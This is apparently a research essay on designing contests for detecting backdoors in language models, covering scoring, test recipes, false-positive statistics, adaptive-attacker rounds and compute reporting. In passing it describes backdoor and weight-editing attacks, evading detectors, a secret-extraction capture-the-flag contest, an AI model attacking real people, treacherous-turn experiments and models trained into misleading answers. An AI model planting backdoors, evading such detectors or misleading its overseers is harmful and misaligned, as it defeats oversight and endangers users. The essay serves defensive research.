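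They see more hope in models that take actions, because an action can contradict a statement. AISI's replications produced such evidence when Mythos 5 attacked targets that it said, when asked, were real people. This doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive anyone, since its answer to a direct question may differ from whatever guided the attack. But researchers can test a detector for harmful actions outside a task's limits without settling that question, because they can label those actions without knowing what the model believed. Anthropic has published the full transcript of the PyPI incident, so outside researchers can try such detectors on it. They can't test probes on the transcript, because probes need access to the model itself.

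## Designing a competition whose result supports a stronger claim

Organizers can't produce genuine deception on demand, but they control most of the other limits on what a win can show. Nearly every improvement requires more money or work, or reduces the number of participants, so it helps to know which claim each one supports.

### Write down the claim first

Organizers should start designing a contest by writing down the claim they hope to make about the winner. For a scanner meant for public model repositories, the claim might be that, given only one fine-tuned language model, the program catches at least 80% of backdoors planted by methods its makers had not seen and flags at most 1% of clean models. This claim rules out giving teams sibling models or lists of payloads, and it makes AUROC the wrong main score. The only drawback of writing the claim first is that organizers can't choose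 a score later.

The Anti-BAD Challenge, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026 for the SaTML conference, ranked teams with a different scoring formula from the one it had announced. It had three tracks (text generation, classification and multilingual tasks) with two tasks each. For each task, teams received three backdoored language models with the same architecture and submitted answers to a set of test inputs, some of which contained triggers. The task description defines the score as utility, the share of clean inputs handled correctly, minus the attack success rate (ASR). The final leaderboard (2026) instead uses the geometric mean of utility and "backdoor mitigation".

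If mitigation means 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR), subtracting the ASR from utility can produce a different winner than taking the geometric mean of utility and mitigation. Suppose one team has a utility of 100% and an ASR of 30%, and another has 84% and 15%. The first team wins by subtraction, 70 to 69. The geometric means are √(100 × 70) = 83.7 and √(84 × 85) = 84.5, so the second team wins. Neither formula is wrong, but users can't tell from either score how much danger remains. The organizers could have directly tested a claim such as "the ASR falls below 5% and utility drops by at most two points."

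### Build test models with unfamiliar recipes

To support the claim that a detector works on models made by another recipe, organizers have to reserve whole recipes for the test set. They might release practice models made with three recipes, test on models made with five, and publish the detection rate for each recipe separately. With 30 backdoored models per recipe, a detector that catches all 30 has a detection rate of at least about 90% for that recipe, at 95% confidence.

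Organizers can take some of their recipes from *BackdoorLLM*, a public benchmark that covers eight attack strategies, including poisoned data, altered weights and manipulation of a model's internal states, on six model architectures. But a diligent team will practice on all eight, so at least some of the test recipes need to be new. The triggers should vary too. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* criticizes the usual assumption that an attacker ties one very specific phrase to one very specific behavior, because that assumption doesn't sufficiently account for models' growing awareness of their situation. Reese and colleagues describe a weight-editing method whose trigger can be a topic, such as computer science, instead of particular words.

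The main difficulty is that a recipe that works on one model may fail on the next. BadEdit, the weight-editing technique, was nearly perfect on GPT-2. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports trying it on six combinations of newer models and tasks. The best ASR was 40%, two others were 21% and 11%, and the remaining three were at or near zero. An organizer who wants five recipes on four base models must therefore test and perhaps repair 20 combinations before the contest opens.

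### Include odd clean models and weak backdoors

The clean models should include some that behave strangely for harmless reasons, because a detector that reacts to strangeness will flag too many models in a real repository. One might overuse double negatives, like the harmless decoy in the sandbagging game, and another might have been openly trained to talk about whales. The most useful kind is a matched control, like those Petrowitsch and colleagues trained for their backdoored models.

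Training a matched control for every backdoored model roughly doubles the cost of training. Organizers also have to decide what to do if an "odd but harmless" model turns out to have a natural backdoor. They could let teams submit evidence with an alarm, such as the input the team recovered. If that input reliably forces a harmful answer, the organizers could list the alarm as a real fault and leave it out of the false positive rate.

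Varying the ASR and the poisoning rate supports a claim about attackers who care more about stealth than reliability. Models with weak backdoors can take almost no extra work to produce, since some of the models that TrojAI's testers left unused had missed the standard for ASR. Low poisoning rates take more work, because many of the resulting models will have no working backdoor.

Organizers should choose these values deliberately and spread them evenly over the test set. After TrojAI's round 4, the testers analyzed which properties of a model affected the detectors, and found that accuracy shifted by an average of 8.4% with the share of training data containing the trigger. But Reese and colleagues say in one passage that larger shares made detection harder, and in another that the teams struggled with smaller ones. They also hadn't controlled how often fog and rain appeared in the pictures.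 Low values far outnumbered high ones, so the testers could draw no firm conclusion about weather and recommended balancing it in future rounds.

### Withhold siblings and payloads

A defender who has downloaded one model has neither its sibling models nor a list of payloads. A contest that withholds both from teams gives a result more relevant to that defender, whichever of the four claims it is testing. CLAS, the 2024 contest on code-writing models, used new payloads in its test phase, according to *MLRC-Bench*, but still gave them to teams.

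Anti-BAD supplied three sibling models per task. The organizers' baseline averages the three models' weights, which shrinks a change made in only one model to a third of its size. The table gives the overall scores in both phases and the average for each track in the test phase. The clean reference is a model trained for the same task without a backdoor.

| Entry | Development, overall | Test, overall | Test: generation | Test: classification | Test: multilingual |
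|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT (first) | 93.1% | 91.0% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 85.6% |
| UNIST (second) | 91.5% | 87.1% | 92.0% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| ptrcklv (third) | 90.0% | 86.8% | 91.7% | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| Clean reference | 90.5% | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Weight averaging | 87.4% | 81.2% | 92.0% | 75.5% | 76.0% |

The organizers highlight that the winner scored higher than the clean reference, but this doesn't mean the winner had a lower ASR than a clean model. A score of 91% could come from a utility of 91% and an ASR of 9%, or from a utility of 98% and an ASR of about 15%. Simple weight averaging also beat the clean reference on text generation, by almost four points. Combining three models may improve their ordinary answers as well as dilute their backdoors, and a defender with only one model would get neither benefit.

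Generation was also the least informative track, because none of the top three teams beat the baseline by more than a rounding error. The winner earned its lead on classification, where averaging did badly. An attacker who expects averaging can also defeat it. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that usually still worked when the defender averaged only two or three models.

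If organizers withhold help, nobody may solve the problem. Jane Street gave no payloads, and no one fully identified two of its three large backdoors. Organizers could instead release the model alone, then the general type of payload, then the exact payload, and score each stage separately. The contest would still produce a ranking, and readers could see how much help the winner needed.

Sequestered testing can stop detectors from comparing the test models with one another. If the organizers start a fresh copy of the detector for each model and delete everything it stored after each run, the detector can't cluster the test set, which the rules of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge allowed.

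### Let attackers reply

To support a claim about adaptive attackers, a contest has to give attackers a turn after the defenders have finished. SaTML 2024 hosted a contest with this format on a neighboring problem. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe how teams tried to protect, and then to extract, a secret string in a chatbot's hidden instructions:

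1. **Defense.** Teams wrote instructions and output filters to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 from revealing the secret. The organizers rejected defenses that spoiled the chatbot's answers to unrelated questions.
2. **Reconnaissance.** Attackers could talk to the finished defenses as much as they liked, with random secrets in place.
3. **Evaluation.** The organizers fixed the secret, limited the number of attempts and scored them.

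Attackers got past every accepted defense at least once. A backdoor contest could use the same order of moves:

1. Detection teams submit finished programs, including the threshold for raising an alarm, and can't change them afterward.
2. Attack teams receive the programs and a stated budget. For example, they might get 100 GPU-hours and 200 trial scans, and have to reach an ASR of 50% with at most 1% poisoned data and at most one point of lost accuracy.
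3. Each attack team submits its training code instead of finished models. The organizers run the code with new triggers and payloads, then run it again with normal answers in place of the payload to make the matched controls.
4. The organizers score each detector on the attack it handles worst.

The third step, which resembles the final round of 2022, prevents an attack team from training a thousand models and submitting the few that happen to evade the detector. The claim should include the budget, as in "No team with 100 GPU-hours and 200 scans got more than a tenth of its models past this detector." Others can check that claim and try to overturn it, which they can't do with a claim like "robust to adaptive attacks."

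This is the most expensive change to the rules, because it adds months to the schedule and organizers have to pay for the final training runs. It also depends on attackers trying hard. The capture-the-flag contest ranked defenses by how few teams broke them, which favors a defense that few teams attacked. Its 65 attacking teams and 44 accepted defenses made 2,860 possible pairings, and the published chats cover 1,186, about 41% of them. Organizers could avoid this bias by assigning every detector to the same number of attack teams and paying attackers as much as defenders.

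### How many clean models a low false positive rate needs

A detector for a public model repository should have to meet a fixed limit on its false positive rate, because backdoors there are presumably rare. Each detector could label every model as backdoored or clean. The organizers would exclude detectors that exceed the limit and rank the rest by the share of backdoored models they catch. But confirming a low false positive rate requires many clean models.

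Suppose that a detector's true false positive rate is *p*. The chance that it flags none of *n* clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show its false-alarm rate is below 1%, a detector therefore has to classify about 300 clean models without a false alarm. The table compares this number with three TrojAI test sets, assuming half of the models in each were clean.

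| Test set | All models | Clean models | Upper limit after no false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI language models, April 2024 | 12 | 6 | 39% |
| TrojAI language models, October 2024 | 136 | 68 | 4.3% |
| TrojAI sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 504 | 252 | 1.2% |
| Contest designed for a 1% limit | – | 300 | 1% |
| Contest designed for a 0.1% limit | – | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The October 2024 round was a great improvement on April's, but even a perfect result would not have ruled out a false-positive rate of one clean model in 23. The sentiment round had the largest test set in the program, yet a perfect result on it would still have fallen just short of the 1% limit. Pooling that test set with the equally large holdout set would have provided enough models to meet the limit.

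TrojAI needed 5 to 10 hours on an A100 graphics processor for each simple image classifier, so 300 clean ones would take 1,500 to 3,000 hours. The organizers of the 2024 SaTML backdoor contest paid 500 Swiss francs for about 100 hours on the same kind of processor. At that price, the clean models would cost 7,500 to 15,000 francs, which a contest like the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, with its $50,000 prize pool, could afford. A 0.1% limit would cost ten times as much, and neither figure includes backdoored models. Detectors also take time to run. One TrojAI round allowed them ten minutes per model, and at that rate a single submission would need 50 hours for the 300 clean models alone.

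Three hundred is also a minimum. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.5%, well within the 1% limit, would flag at least one of the 300 clean models about 78% of the time and so fail the test. Allowing one false alarm makes such a detector less likely to fail, but raises the number of clean models needed for the same limit to about 475.

The formula assumes that the clean models are independent draws from the population of interest. If the organizers make 30 models with each of ten recipes, a detector may flag nearly every model from one recipe and none from the others. In the extreme case, the contest has tested only ten independent cases instead of 300, and a result with no false alarms is compatible with false alarms on up to 26% of new recipes. Many recipes with a few models each are therefore better than a few recipes with many models each, although each new recipe takes extra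 work.

Fine-tuned models from public repositories would be cheaper and more varied, but nobody can certify that they are clean. Organizers could include them as an unscored test and publish how many each detector flags. If a detector flags a fifth of them, either backdoors are far more common than believed or the detector produces too many false positives to be ready for use.

### Sequester the test models and report compute

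Running the teams' software on the organizers' machines, as TrojAI did, protects every other part of the design but makes extra work for the teams. TrojAI's teams had to package their programs and all the supporting software into a single container file and share it through Google Drive. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes, ran them and returned the logs. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that research code is often written to run with its developers supervising, and that fixing a program that failed to start could be slow.

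NIST made it easier to submit containers by providing a template, a small test server for finding mistakes, and a second track that used the same hidden models but skipped some of the software checks. Because of those checks, the official track produced programs that could retrain themselves on a new set of similar models. Such programs remain useful long after the contest, for instance as the fixed targets that attackers need. TrojAI still attracted fewer outside researchers than its managers had hoped, though the final report doesn't attribute this to the containers.

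Reporting compute supports a claim that a method is practical as well as accurate. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge offered two $500 awards for efficiency, one for the best method that used fewer than 50 training networks and one for the best team working with $100 of donated computing credit. The Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules* instead required test-phase solutions to finish within 24 hours on one A100. The top three teams also had to submit a detailed report and code that reproduced their results within the same time limit.

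A limit on computing in the final run does not cover development, when Anti-BAD let teams use as much computing as they wanted. Organizers should ask each team for three figures: the number of labeled models it used, the GPU-hours it spent building the detector, and the time per scan. Organizers can easily check the first and last by running the code. They have to trust the team's report of GPU-hours, but it takes only a few minutes to provide.

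Compute grants cost more and also affect who can enter. For the 2024 SaTML backdoor contest, Rando and colleagues approved all five applications they received, mostly from undergraduates. The five grants of 500 francs each came to 2,500 francs, less than half of the $7,000 in prizes. Two of the three winning teams, Krystof Mitka and Cod, could not have taken part without them. The contest would then have had only one of the two teams that exploited the sibling models.

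### Keep a holdout set, with reference entries

A holdout set supports the most modest claim, that a method works on new models made with the same recipe, but it doubles the cost of the test models. Limiting feedback, as the Ladder mechanism does, slows overfitting but can't replace new models.

Anti-BAD released new models for its test phase and, according to its starter kit, cut the number of submissions from 270 in development to 14. The results suggest that the top teams overfit little. The leading three finished in the same order in both phases. All three scored lower in the test phase, but the winner lost only 2.1 points, while the clean reference lost 3.1 and weight averaging lost 6.2. Nobody had tuned the clean reference to the development leaderboard, so its drop probably means that the new tasks were harder. Without this comparison, the winner's lower score might have looked like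 overfitting. Organizers can make the comparison with almost no extra effort by running the same reference entries in every phase.

Teams may not miss feedback that organizers withhold to protect a holdout set. The 2024 SaTML contest let teams try their triggers on part of the private test set a month before the deadline. Teams made three submissions to this trial, two of them invalid, and none came from an eventual winner.

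### Add misbehavior that nobody planted

Only unplanted cases can support a claim about unplanted deception, and organizers can't reliably produce them. TrojAI's testers tried to get game-playing agents to develop a "treacherous turn", in which an agent hides an unwanted behavior until its overseers can no longer prevent it, without planting it. They built simple games in which a signal or another agent represented the overseer and the rewards favored such a turn, but none of the agents developed one. The testers could easily plant the same behavior by poisoning the training data or having an agent imitate examples.

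A more promising source is ordinary training with a flawed reward. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, such training taught models to write wrong answers that people accepted. Organizers could repeat this with several open models and reward signals, and ask teams to pick out the misleading answers. The costs would include paying people to judge the answers, since the misbehavior consists of fooling them. The label would be "misleading" rather than "deceptive", because nobody can tell what such a model intends.

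Real incidents, such as the PyPI attack, are rarer and suit fewer kinds of detector. Organizers should report results on any such cases separately. If they averaged five unplanted cases with 300 planted ones, the five would hardly affect the score, yet the winner could advertise success on "planted and unplanted misbehavior". Reporting separately that the winner caught two of the five would provide only weak evidence, but it wouldn't mislead readers.

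### Fewer teams and stronger attacks

Harder rules may drive teams away. Rando and colleagues already describe competitions as demanding to organize, with little reward and doubtful value for frontier research. Anti-BAD's leaderboard shrank from 14 entries in the development phase to nine in the test phase.

But difficulty may deter teams less than the effort and expense of getting started. The capture-the-flag contest let rivals attack every team's defense, yet 163 teams registered and 39 of them submitted defenses. Teams could enter through a web page, without a GPU, and each received $20 in credits to use the chatbots. The comparison with backdoor competitions isn't entirely fair, because writing prompts is easier than searching for triggers. It still suggests that organizers should spend money on grants, templates and a simple first round before making the final round any easier.

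One excellent detector is enough to show that detection is possible, even if only five teams entered. But the strength of a claim that a detector resists attack depends on how many capable people tried to beat it, so if organizers have to choose, they should spend more on recruiting attackers than defenders.

The other objection is that a contest for stronger attacks will teach real attackers. This is a real risk because the winning entry would be a tested method for evading the best available detectors. However, anyone can already use the strategies in *BackdoorLLM* and practice privately against public detectors. A contest at least lets defenders see the resulting attacks. BadEdit's failures on newer models also suggest that some published attacks quickly become less useful.

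The danger of releasing an attack depends on the kind of model it targets. An attack on digit classifiers is almost useless to a criminal. Rando and colleagues released backdoored Llama-2 models that answer harmful requests, reasoning that models of that size know little about illegal activities that isn't easy to find online. That reasoning would not apply to a reliable attack that needs few resources and works on the models companies use today.

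For such attacks, organizers could publish the scores immediately, give the code to the detection teams, and release it to everyone several months later. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge already required prizewinners to share their methods, code and models with the organizers. Permanent secrecy would be a mistake, because later teams could never test their detectors against the most damaging attack.
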